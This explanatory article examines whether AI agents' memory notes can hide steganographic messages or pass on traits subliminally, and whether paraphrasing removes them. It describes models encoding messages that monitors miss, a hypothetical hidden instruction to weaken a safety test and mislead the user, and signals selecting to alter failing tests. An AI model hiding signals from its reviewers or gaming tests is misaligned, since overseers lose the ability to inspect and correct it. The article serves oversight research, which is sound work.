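# Hidden encoding in the written memory of AI agents, and whether paraphrasing removes it

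## How could a harmless-looking memory note carry something hidden?

An AI agent combines a large language model (LLM), a program that continues the text it receives, with software that lets it run commands, search the web, edit files or send messages. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists reasoning, planning, perception, memory and tool use as what an agent usually has beyond the bare model. Memory matters because the model itself does not change between sessions. Each session starts from the same parameters (the numbers set during training) and a prompt (the text the software gives the model). *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant without memory that, every Monday, works out the directory layout again, rereads the same README file and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

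Agent memory often consists of notes in ordinary language. An agent saves them in one session, and the software puts them into its prompt, or another agent's prompt, in a later one. The model that saves a note is its writer, and the model that later uses it is its reader, though the two are often the same model in different sessions. People can read the notes too, which makes them easier to supervise than most of what happens in an AI system. But a note's wording could steer its reader even if a person who checks the note finds nothing wrong. An obvious remedy is to have another model paraphrase or summarize the notes before any agent uses them again.

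### The path of a note

As of 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, keeps its memory for each project in a directory of plain markdown files (text with light formatting marks), according to the company's documentation. The directory has an index called MEMORY.md and one topic file per memory. Claude, the model inside the product, writes four kinds of note: the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing work, and places to look for outside information. At the start of every conversation, the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. Claude opens the topic files only when it needs them. Users can read, edit or delete all of these files. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, so a note can remain after the transcript of the session that produced it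 is gone.

OpenAI's *Memories* describes a feature of its coding agent, Codex, that is off by default and works in the background. Once a session has been idle for long enough, a model extracts useful material from it, and a further step consolidates extracts from many sessions into summaries and lasting entries. The software redacts secrets and inserts the result into future sessions. OpenAI recommends reviewing the memory files before sharing them, but advises against relying on hand edits as the main means of control.

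Du writes the general pattern as two equations. In a slightly shortened form they are:

action = π(input, R(M, input), goals)

new M = U(M, input, action, feedback)

Here M is the memory store, R retrieves notes from it, π is the model that chooses actions, and U updates the store. The retrieved notes influence the action, which influences the next notes, so one bad write can affect many later steps. Hu and colleagues divide this process into formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation includes the memory-write step, in which the agent or its software extracts, summarizes or copies text into the store. Evolution covers merging a stored note with duplicates, correcting it and deleting it.

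Models already do much of that upkeep. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process in which a model reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and stale entries replaced. The process doesn't change the old store, and a developer can inspect the new one and discard it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) also describes automatic updates as an alternative to review. This rewriting, which Anthropic presents as housekeeping, means that an agent may act on sentences that no person has seen and that the original writer did not compose.

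Suppose a person does look. Here is an invented note of the kind a coding agent might save:

> The nightly export often fails when the orders table is large. Split the job by region before you start it. Check the totals afterwards, and tell Maria if they differ.

A careful reviewer would ask whether the export really fails on large tables, whether splitting it by region is sound advice, and whether Maria is the right person to tell. The reviewer would also look for a password, a string of meaningless characters, or instructions that nobody gave, such as a request to send the totals to an outside address. These are all checks on the note's content, as is Codex's automatic redaction of secrets. Nobody asks why the agent wrote "often" instead of "frequently", and ordinarily there is no reason to.

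### The prisoners and their warden

Steganography hides a message in text that appears to contain none. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) distinguishes it from cryptography, which conceals a message's meaning but not its existence. The standard example is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but a warden inspects every letter between them. If the warden finds anything encrypted, they go into solitary confinement, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent. Researchers usually assume that the warden knows the general method and lacks only a secret key that Alice and Bob have agreed on.

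For agent memory, Alice is the writer, Bob is the reader and the warden is whoever reviews the notes. Alice and Bob need some earlier contact to agree on their key, but a writer and a reader that are the same model already share all their parameters, so they might interpret a phrase in the same unusual way without any contact. However, the reader has no memory of the writer's session, so any convention between them has to be in the parameters, the prompt or the notes themselves.

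A passive warden reads letters without changing them. Cachin's *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (2000) treats this warden's task as a statistical test of whether a letter comes from the distribution of innocent letters or the distribution of letters with something hidden in them. The relative entropy between the two distributions, ε, measures in bits how much they differ. If ε is zero, the warden can do no better than guess. If the warden never accuses an innocent prisoner, the chance of missing a hidden message is at least 2^(−ε), which is 93 percent when ε = 0.1.

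Having more letters to examine helps the warden. Over a hundred independent letters of that kind, the distances add up to 10 bits, and the lower limit on the chance of missing the hidden messages falls to about one in a thousand. But the calculation assumes the warden knows both distributions, and a person who looks through an agent's notes knows neither. Cachin also warns that the theory is only as good as its model of innocent text. Random strings would hide messages perfectly if innocent letters were also random strings, but a warden wouldn't let prisoners exchange random strings.

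An active warden changes the letters, and can destroy a hidden message without finding or even suspecting it. Anderson and Petitcolas describe postal censors who deleted the X's that lovers put at the end of letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments and rephrased telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The change kept the meaning of the telegram but seems to have destroyed a message hidden in its wording.

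Paraphrasing an agent's notes does the same thing as an active warden altering prisoners' messages. This is called sanitization, which means changing stored text to remove hidden information while keeping the useful meaning. The model that paraphrases is called the rewriting model. According to Anderson and Petitcolas, an active warden can block the channel completely only if the warden understands the communication as well as the prisoners do and the meaning separates cleanly from the part that is free to vary. A rewriting model may fail the first condition if it is weaker than the agent that wrote the note, and the second if small changes in phrasing also change the note's meaning.

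### Three routes into a note

The case closest to the prisoners is a deliberate code. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) describe such a code in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Where several phrasings would serve the user equally well, the model's choice among them can carry information that it decodes later in the same text. With agent memory, the decoding would happen in another session. Roger and Greenblatt also suggest that a model could learn to do this without being taught, if training rewards correct answers but penalizes some of the steps that lead to them. Developers could create a similar pressure if they rewarded an agent for its results and penalized certain statements in its notes. The code works only if the writer can encode the information and the reader can decode it, in text that still reads naturally.

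Idiosyncratic phrasing can carry something hidden without a code or any intention to hide it, because a model may respond to certain words in ways no human reader would expect. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) reports an informal experiment with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. Researchers added an invented word to the model and trained only that word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, until using the word to request an answer produced a single sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms of the invented word, its suggestions included "lack". *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) recounts that adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions made the responses substantially shorter.

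Such a word is called a machine-only synonym because it affects the model but makes little sense to people. This evidence is directly relevant to memory because "lack" is an ordinary English word that worked when the model read it in a prompt. But the evidence is limited, since it comes from one small model and one word, and the researchers found the word by asking for it. A reviewer might also notice that "a lack answer" is strange English. A phrase that had the same effect but sounded more natural would be harder to notice, though the experiment does not show that such phrases are common.

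A memory note could also carry a trait signal that no one intended. A trait is a stable tendency of a model, such as a preference or a disposition to misbehave. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* documents subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait by training on text from the teacher that has no visible connection to the trait. This requires the two models to have the same or closely matched base models. The text need not contain a message that a reviewer could decode.

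### Text in a prompt and text in training

That last result concerns training, but most memory notes are never used for training. A note is usually placed in a prompt, where it doesn't change the reader's parameters and affects the reader only while it is present. If the user deletes the file, later sessions start without it, although the reader may already have written new notes under its influence.

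Even an explicit instruction in a memory note has limited influence on an agent. Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code's memory as context, not enforced configuration, and directs users to a separate mechanism if they need to block an action regardless of what Claude decides. A hidden signal in a note would have to compete with everything else in the prompt, including the user's plain requests.

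Stored notes can also become training data. OpenAI's *Chronicle* documents a Codex feature that builds memories from screen captures. When Codex uses these memories in a later session, it may include their contents in that session's context, and OpenAI may also use them to improve its models if the user's settings allow it. Because training changes a model's parameters, whatever the model learns from the notes remains after someone deletes them, and it can appear in sessions unrelated to the original user.

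Findings about training a model on text are weak evidence about what happens when a model reads that text in a prompt, and vice versa. A student model that changes after training on thousands of examples may not change when it reads a few of them in a prompt. A word like "lack" can affect a model that reads it in a prompt without any further training.

### How much room the wording leaves

Entropy, the basic measure of information theory, can be used to set an upper limit on how much information a text's wording can hide. Suppose someone knows a writer's habits thoroughly and has to identify which text the writer produced by asking yes-or-no questions. Entropy is roughly the average number of questions they need with the best strategy. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a choice among four equally likely options has two bits, and a text that can be predicted with certainty has zero.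 In Cachin's notation, the formula is H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), where the sum runs over all possible texts x.

The entropy of a note splits into two parts:

H(text) = H(content) + H(wording given content)

Content information comes from the facts, examples, names and advice the writer chose to include, while wording information comes from the choice among phrasings with the same meaning. The second term is a conditional entropy, which measures the average uncertainty about the text that remains once its content is known. The equation is exact if every text has one definite content, because the text then determines the content and no information is counted twice.

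Anderson and Petitcolas reach the same division through data compression. They group messages with the same meaning into equivalence classes. A program that only has to preserve meaning can keep one message from each class, so its output can be smaller than that of a program that has to preserve every word. The difference in size is an upper bound on how much the choice of wording can hide. They add that the bound does not assure either side of safety, since the prisoners cannot use it to work out how much they can hide before a capable warden notices.

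The invented note about the nightly export has at least ten places where two words would do equally well: often or frequently, fails or breaks, large or big, split or divide, start or begin, check or verify, totals or sums, afterwards or afterward, tell or inform, differ or disagree. With the other choice at every place it becomes:

> The nightly export frequently breaks when the orders table is big. Divide the job by region before you begin it. Verify the sums afterward, and inform Maria if they disagree.

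By making ten independent choices between two interchangeable words, a writer can produce 2^10, or 1,024, different notes with the same meaning, and any of them would pass the review. If the writer is equally likely to use either word, each choice carries one bit and the note carries ten bits.

In practice, writers favor some words over others. Suppose the writer normally picks the first word of each pair nine times out of ten and has to keep to that frequency to avoid notice. Each place then holds about 0.47 bits, and the whole note holds fewer than five. Other free choices, such as the order of the sentences, raise the total. The line between the two terms is also partly a matter of judgment. For most purposes "large" and "big" are interchangeable, but the family in the telegram evidently saw a difference between "dead" and "deceased". A rewriting model that changes only the wording doesn't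 change the first term, so anything the writer conveys through its choice of facts remains.

### Spelling out a behavior or selecting one

Whether ten bits is a lot depends on what the hidden message has to do. For comparison, Roger and Greenblatt measured the answers that the small, 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 gave to a varied set of everyday requests. The average answer was 1,274 characters long and had 783 bits of entropy, counting both content and wording, or about 0.6 bits per character.

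A hidden instruction might tell a later agent to weaken a certain safety test, when to do so, and how to describe the change to the user. That might take 400 characters, or about 250 bits at the same rate. The writer would need 25 notes with ten free places each, and the reader would have to retrieve all of them and decode them in the right order. The instruction would probably need more than 250 bits, because an unexpected instruction takes more bits to encode than an ordinary answer of the same length.

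A hidden signal needs far fewer bits if it only has to select a behavior that the reader already has. An agent that meets a failing test might repair the code, ask the user, skip the test, or alter the test until it passes. If the reader can already do all four, a signal that picks one needs log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which is two of the ten word choices in the note about the export. Anthropic's persona selection model, a 2026 proposal for how to think about AI assistants, gives some reason to think that models have many behaviors to select from. According to the proposal, an LLM learns in training to simulate a vast range of characters, and the assistant that users meet is one of them. It does not measure how easily a note's wording could bring out a different character.

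Two bits are enough only if the reader already connects a particular pattern of words with a particular behavior. The description of the behavior, which made the spelled-out instruction so long, is then stored in the reader's parameters or in some earlier agreement. If the writer uses a deliberate code, both writer and reader must have the table that links patterns to behaviors. An idiosyncratic phrase works only if training accidentally created the link, as it apparently did for "lack" and short answers.

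Because such selection takes only a few bits, a shortage of room in the text will not prevent it, even after sanitization, though that does not make it likely. When Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing under favorable conditions, at most about three hidden bits per kilobyte of text still got through. That is far too few for the 250-bit instruction but enough to choose among four behaviors.

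## Do current models hide information in ordinary text?

The few bits that survive a paraphrase matter only if some model uses them. A model may be able to encode a message when prompted to, yet never do so otherwise. Encoding is also useless unless the reader can decode the message in a later session. Most of the evidence comes from short test messages and from the reasoning that models write before they answer, so it bears on memory notes only indirectly.

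### Encoding on instruction

Models can hide a short message when a prompt supplies both the message and the method, but some do it much better than others. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all smaller and cheaper members of their families, without any training. Each model received everyday requests, such as a request for travel advice, along with a private message and a rule for encoding it. Each wrote 400 texts under each of six rules, for a total of 7,200 texts. A decoder then tried to recover the message, with the text, the request and the rule in its prompt. The decoder was initially the same model that had written the text.

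Earlier studies usually counted only whether the decoder's answer matched the message. When it doesn't match, either the encoder failed to put the message in or the decoder failed to get it out. To tell these apart, Tailor and colleagues wrote a program that searches each text for the message directly. It found 168 texts that contained the message although the decoder had missed it. In 706 texts, it found the message in a pattern of word lengths or first letters that the rule had not prescribed. The researchers devised some of these searches after looking at the texts, so they call the findings exploratory. But the same searches found no match in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages, which puts the rate of accidental matches below about 0.2 percent (3/1,500) with 95 percent confidence.

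Gemini wrote 675 of the 706 texts, Claude wrote 23, and GPT-5.4-mini wrote 8. GPT-5.4-mini sometimes failed in very simple ways. For example, 337 of the 400 texts it wrote under a rule requiring a minimum number of sentences had too few.

The decoders differed even more. Given the same rule and the same 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude recovered one. All three could decode almost any message that appeared openly as a string in a standard computer encoding, so the hard part was largely finding which feature of the text carried the message. On another 72 of Gemini's texts, instructions on where to look raised Claude's successes from 5 to 57 and GPT-5.4-mini's from 16 to 30. So if a second model checks an agent's notes and finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the notes contain no hidden message, especially if the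 second model comes from a different family.

A correct answer can also be misleading, because the model may not have decoded the whole message. When Tailor and colleagues edited texts to change one letter of the hidden message, Gemini still gave the original message in 44 of 58 cases and the altered one in only four. When they replaced the whole message, it gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Gemini probably extracts part of the message and guesses the rest from what would make a sensible word. Guessing this way can repair small amounts of damage, but it also means that the decoder receives less information than its score suggests.

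None of these scores measures whether a reviewer would find the text suspicious. A much more demanding test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, did include a monitor. While working on a software task, the model had to solve an unrelated mathematics problem and hide the numerical answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens (words or pieces of words) to solve. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions and was told to look for irrelevant mathematics detected the hidden work every time. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, almost completely failed some problems that it could usually solve as its main task. OpenAI concludes that Astra cannot conceal reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text, and reports no evidence that it does so.

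*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from the same month, draws a narrower conclusion, because long calculations are unusually hard to do without writing them down and the monitor knew what kind of secret to look for. The commentary also notes that written reasoning can help a model do something forbidden without being encoded. For example, writing train times in a notebook could help someone plot a revolution, even if the secret police will read it. In a memory note, the train times would be content information, and a faithful paraphrase would keep them.

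OpenAI's test also omits the case most relevant to agent memory, a two-bit signal that selects a behavior. Sending that signal requires choosing two words, not concealing thousands of tokens of reasoning. A model that fails at the mathematics could therefore still send it, provided the reader interpreted the words as intended.

### Decoding without an agreed code

A model that reads a memory note is not given a rule for decoding it. If the same model wrote the note, having the same parameters might let it decode the note without a rule. Researchers tested this by prompting several models to encode a short message using any method. The encoder and decoder had the same list of numbers to use as a secret key, but no agreed way to use it. The best encoder was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. DeepSeek and Gemini models decoded its messages as often as o3-mini did, so sharing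 its parameters gave no advantage.

Shared parameters helped somewhat more when the models also had to come up with the key. GPT-4.1 could decode about half of the messages it had correctly encoded, and other models did worse. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on text that repeatedly mentioned one possible key. It chose that key more often, and no other model could decode its messages. A model's parameters can therefore hold a private convention, but the researchers deliberately trained this one into the model. Companies train their models in increasingly different ways, and some of that training might create similar preferences by accident, though the experiment doesn't show this.

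Hiding the message in natural text was harder. The researchers asked o3-mini to write something that would not look suspicious to another model acting as overseer. It had to work out the encoding without running code, and it often made mistakes. It also often ignored the key, so a decoder without the key was as likely to recover the message as one with it. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex can run programs, which would remove the encoding mistakes. But the prompts in these experiments set up the task for both the encoder and the decoder, while the reader of an ordinary memory note has no particular reason to look for a message.

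Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that some frontier agents that had not agreed on a code beforehand came to share private meanings through ordinary messages as they worked together, without further training.

### Encoding that nobody asked for

Tests that instruct a model to hide information measure only its ability to do so. The most direct evidence on what models do when nobody mentions hidden messages comes from Fabien Roger's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (2025). A scratchpad is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before answering. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, might teach it to store extra information in the text's form, for example by using a numbered list instead of a bulleted one and relying on the difference a few lines later. If so, a paraphrase that kept the mathematics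 but changed the form should make the scratchpad less useful.

Roger collected 10,000 scratchpads in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved mathematics problems correctly. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased them following standardization rules. Roger then trained the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the model before it learned to reason this way) on either the originals or the paraphrases, and tested both versions on 1,500 attempts at problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. Their accuracy was nearly the same. This result concerns training text, although the model trained on the paraphrases then wrote and used its own scratchpads in their style.

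Roger tested whether the scratchpads mattered by training one model to leave them empty and another to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did badly, so the content of the reasoning helped, and the extra computation from producing more text could not replace it. Paraphrasing the scratchpads in separate pieces, which made the style less consistent, gave slightly worse results. Four weaker base models were much less accurate overall, but for them too it made little difference whether they had learned from originals or paraphrases.

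The paraphrases might have left part of a code intact. If they broke only a fifth of the links between form and meaning, and accuracy falls in proportion to the links broken, then breaking all of them would lower accuracy by five times the observed gap, or about 7 percentage points. Having a scratchpad raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so even on this pessimistic assumption most of the benefit came from the text's ordinary meaning.

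Other objections are harder to quantify. The paraphraser belonged to the same family of models, so it might have preserved a pattern that both models used. A model may also have little reason to hide anything in mathematics, because it can write every useful step openly. Roger did not test a model whose training penalized certain statements, where the pressure to encode would be greater. The base model might also have failed to learn a subtle code from the original scratchpads, in which case removing the code by paraphrasing would not have lowered its accuracy. But training on the originals brought it close to the accuracy of the model that wrote them, so any code it missed could have contributed little to that model's accuracy.

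Such a code could develop more easily in a scratchpad than in a memory note. The model reads its scratchpad moments after writing it, and training rewards whatever improves the answer. A memory note has to work in another session, and any reward for it comes later and less directly. Roger's result is therefore some evidence against unprompted codes in memory notes too, at least for models of that generation.

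### Odd phrasing in reasoning text

Reasoning models write strangely at times. In 2025 Roger noted that they sometimes switched languages mid-scratchpad, although their visible reasoning otherwise looked close to a person's. *What is reasoning*, an August 2026 blog post by a software developer, says that the reasoning text of OpenAI's GPT models "sounds really funny".

The examples from GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined Astra's raw reasoning, and OpenAI published the results. AISI found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally follow it, but unclear phrases appear more often. AISI expected that someone who knew the context would understand some of these phrases, such as the names of classification levels in OpenAI's cybersecurity rules,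 but not all of them. These observations came from single exchanges, and AISI had preliminary evidence that the reasoning may become less legible later in long tasks.

An odd phrase could be part of a code, a habit or noise. In a code, the phrase stands for something other than its apparent meaning, and the model's later behavior depends on it. A habit is a regular way of writing, such as shorthand or a stock phrase, that needs no second meaning. Noise has no regular pattern and no effect. Readers often can't tell which it is from the text alone. Replacing the phrase with a plain equivalent can help, because a change in the model's behavior would show that the wording mattered.

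Roger made such replacements in thousands of scratchpads and found almost no effect, which suggests that the oddities in that model's mathematical reasoning were habits or noise. The phrases from Astra that AISI expected to make sense in context are probably shorthand. The rest are uncertain, because a legibility test measures whether people understand the text, not whether the model relies on it.

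Rewording a text can change a model's behavior even if the text contained no code. In exploratory work, Roger found that asking a model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, without paraphrasing anything, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7 percent. An unfamiliar format can itself impair a model's reasoning. A habit of phrasing can also influence a reader without being a code, as when the word "lack" shortened Gemma's answers. Such phrasing may not survive when an agent writes its notes to memory.

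### How long a null result lasts

A search for hidden messages can find only the patterns it covers. For one of the rules that Tailor and colleagues used, their original program looked for literal strings of binary digits and found none in Gemini's 400 texts. But Gemini was encoding the messages in another form, and it recovered the private message from 331 of those texts. Someone relying on the program alone would have wrongly concluded that Gemini could not follow the rule.

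Findings that models lack an ability also become outdated as models improve. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over their visible reasoning and presented this as reassuring for safety. By September this was much less true. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's figures for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, in which GPT-5.5 Thinking controlled its text in 1.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 percent. In a separate test by AISI, Astra followed the constraint it was given in 93 percent of samples and Sol in 48 percent.

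AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes the same trend across models, with newer ones better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and AISI gives no figures for how often models do it in ordinary use. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this kind of control. Developers use both methods for other reasons, so control may keep rising even if no one intends it to.

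Avoiding a topic and encoding a message are different tasks, but both require a model to keep its wording within a constraint while it does something else. Better control over wording therefore makes it more likely that a newer model would pass an encoding test that an older one failed. That control is weaker over long stretches of text, but this offers little protection for agent memory, because a typical note is only a few sentences long.

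A model's inclination to hide information matters in practice only once it can encode something useful. Safety then depends on evidence about what the model does unprompted, and such evidence applies to a particular model and the way its developers trained it. Roger's comparison covers an early version of a 2025 model on mathematics problems, so a newer model would need its own comparison. If the new comparison found a gap of 5 percentage points, then under the same pessimistic assumption, hidden encoding could account for as much as 25 points of the newer model's accuracy.

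## Can text pass on a trait that nobody put there on purpose?

Roger's test checks whether a model stores information in its text and uses it later. Subliminal learning does not require this, because the student picks up the teacher's trait by training on seemingly unrelated text. Subliminal learning therefore applies directly to agent memory only when a developer trains a model on stored notes.

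### From a love of owls to a list of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, and most later studies copy their procedure. Researchers first give a teacher model a trait through its system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tell the teacher that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and a program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The student, which begins as an unmodified copy of the same model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without the teacher's system prompt. The researchers then ask the student for its favorite animal in 50 different ways and count how often it names the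 teacher's favorite.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in these tests, mentioned a wolf in 8.9 percent of its answers before any training. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned one in 50.4 percent of its answers in the best run with its default system prompt. The change can go beyond a single word, as students of cat-loving teachers give answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

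*Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) recounts the best-known of the original experiments, in which a copy of GPT-4.1 came to prefer owls after training on number lists from another copy that preferred owls. Cloud and colleagues also passed on misalignment by training a student model on the reasoning that a misaligned teacher model wrote before its answers. Animal preferences transferred reliably in the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the Qwen model only preferences for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes did. Nothing transferred when the teacher and student had different base models, such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

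Teachers pass on a preference even when no prompt asks them to. Some prompts tell the teacher to imbue its answers with its love for the animal. A model could take that as a request to hide something, so the signal in those cases may not be unintended. But teachers that acquired their preference through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, pass it on without any instruction. The effect also occurs when researchers use no such prompt and instead alter the teacher's internal activity while it writes.

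### A few revealing tokens

An early explanation, from the Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), was that some tokens are entangled, so training that makes a certain number more likely also makes an unrelated word such as "owl" more likely. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues then trained student models only on tokens without this link, and the trait still transferred (*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, 2026).

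They point instead to divergence tokens, the places in a text where teachers with different traits would choose differently. Suppose a list has reached "412, 533" and a cat-loving teacher would most likely continue with a 6, while an owl-loving teacher would choose a 7. The next digit then gives the student some information about the teacher. At most other places, both teachers would write the same thing. Divergence tokens make up roughly 5 to 18 percent of the text, and leaving them out of the training mostly removes the transfer. *A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports a similar result. Transfer was 1.17 times its usual level when students trained on only the 12 percent of tokens where two teachers diverged, and 0.14 times when they trained on everything else.

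Many traits might favor the same digit at a given position. Feng (2026) notes in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* that only the teacher's actual trait is consistent with all the divergence tokens, so a greater variety of these tokens identifies the trait more precisely.

Models differ in how much of the signal lies in the choice of numbers and how much in their order. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in the training lists with a random one, keeping each number about as frequent as in the biased teacher's lists. In three versions of Pythia-160M, a very small model, students trained on these lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer. In four versions of the larger OLMo-1B, they kept only 5 to 36 percent. When earlier researchers shuffled the numbers in lists from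 still larger models, most of the transfer disappeared. A reviewer therefore can't rely on any one statistic, such as how often each number appears, to tell whether texts carry a trait.

### A direction in the model's activations

Divergence tokens locate the signal but don't explain why a student that learns to prefer certain digits also comes to prefer cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, added to the activations to push the model's behavior in some direction, such as toward talking about cats. According to Blank and colleagues, a system prompt like "You love cats" has roughly the same effect as adding a steering vector, and training teaches the student to add a similar vector by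 itself.

They measure the two vectors as average differences:

v_teacher = average of [h(trait prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average of [h_trained(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

Here x is a request to continue a list of numbers, h gives the original model's activations, and h_trained gives the student's activations after training. As training went on, the student's vector pointed increasingly in the same direction as the teacher's. In students trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

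Blank and colleagues then intervened on both models. When they removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations but kept the system prompt, students trained on the resulting numbers picked up almost none of the trait. When they removed the prompt and added v_teacher, the trait did transfer. So in the teacher, the vector is close to both necessary and sufficient for transfer. The evidence for the student is weaker. Adding v_student to the original model made it express the trait without any training, though for Qwen and cats the effect was smaller than that of training. Undoing the change along v_student in a trained student removed more than half, but not all, of the trait-related behavior.

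If this is right, it explains how numbers can carry a preference for cats. Adding the vector makes a model talk about cats, but it also affects unrelated text, such as by slightly changing the odds of certain digits. The filter removes mentions of cats but leaves these changes in the digits. Adding the same vector helps the student learn to predict those digits, and also makes it talk about cats. The side effects depend on how a particular model represents cats, so the same vector would be little help to a different model. In one test, steering OLMo with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

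The theory also predicts which traits transfer. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals, and students tended to learn a preference for those whose vectors could change the original model's stated preference. The raccoon, rabbit, giraffe and frog vectors had no such effect, and students did not learn those preferences. Tang and colleagues found a similar association in Pythia, but it disappeared once they controlled for how strongly the teacher expressed its preference, so a vector may fail to steer the model because it came from a weakly biased teacher.

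*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports a more serious problem for the idea that a student only needs to learn a vector. If that were true, it should be enough to train a vector on the teacher's numbers and leave the rest of the model unchanged. This worked even better than the usual training when the teacher was steered, but it produced no reliable transfer when the teacher was prompted. A single vector may therefore describe much, but not all, of what a student learns from a prompted teacher.

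### Many weak correlations

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, give an account that uses only the probabilities a model assigns to text. For a system prompt s, a user's prompt p and a response r, they assume that

log P(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩

The function φ turns the system prompt into a vector, and ψ turns the prompt and response into another. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. Measurements on real models support the approximation for vectors of about 10,000 entries. Subtracting the same expression for an empty system prompt, ∅, gives

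log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s) − φ(∅)⟩

The left side measures how much more likely the response becomes when the model has the system prompt. The difference φ(s) − φ(∅) is the direction in which the system prompt moves the model. If s is "You really love owls", the response "I really love owls" has a large positive product with that direction. For a list of numbers, the product is usually close to zero but rarely exactly zero.

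Syla and Li (2026) apply this to training in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. Training without a system prompt raises the sum of log P(r | p) over the examples. By the first formula, that sum is roughly the inner product of φ(∅) with the total of the examples' ψ vectors, so training should move φ(∅) toward that total. If the total points even slightly in the owl direction, the model starts to behave without a system prompt as if it had the owl prompt. The argument assumes that training hardly changes ψ.

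Lists from an owl-loving teacher meet this condition on average. The left side, averaged over text that this teacher writes, is the relative entropy between its outputs with and without the system prompt. Cachin used this quantity to measure the warden's chances, and it is never negative. Suppose, with invented figures, that it averages 0.01 per list and varies randomly by about 0.14 from one list to the next. Nobody could recognize the trait from a single list. Over 10,000 independent lists, however, the total would average 100, with random variation of only about 14. A reviewer who reads notes one at a time would miss such a signal, but training adds it up across all of them.

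The same reasoning implies that the text doesn't have to come from a biased teacher. Aden-Ali and colleagues took an ordinary dataset and selected the examples that correlated most with a chosen system prompt. A student trained on one such selection began to answer in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. The selections also worked on students from other model families. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* likewise reports that normal-looking text passed on positive sentiment about Catholicism or Stalin between families. The number lists in the original experiments, by contrast, passed on almost nothing between families. Different models probably respond more similarly to prose than to arbitrary digits. Memory notes are prose, so training a different model on them may give less protection than the number experiments suggest.

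### Is it only an artifact of cheap training?

Most of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. LoRA leaves each large table of weights, W₀, as it is and learns a correction to it from two much thinner tables, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the width of the thin tables, and α controls the size of the correction. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. That limit might lead a student to learn, as a shortcut, the preference that makes the teacher produce certain numbers more often, rather than memorize which numbers those are.

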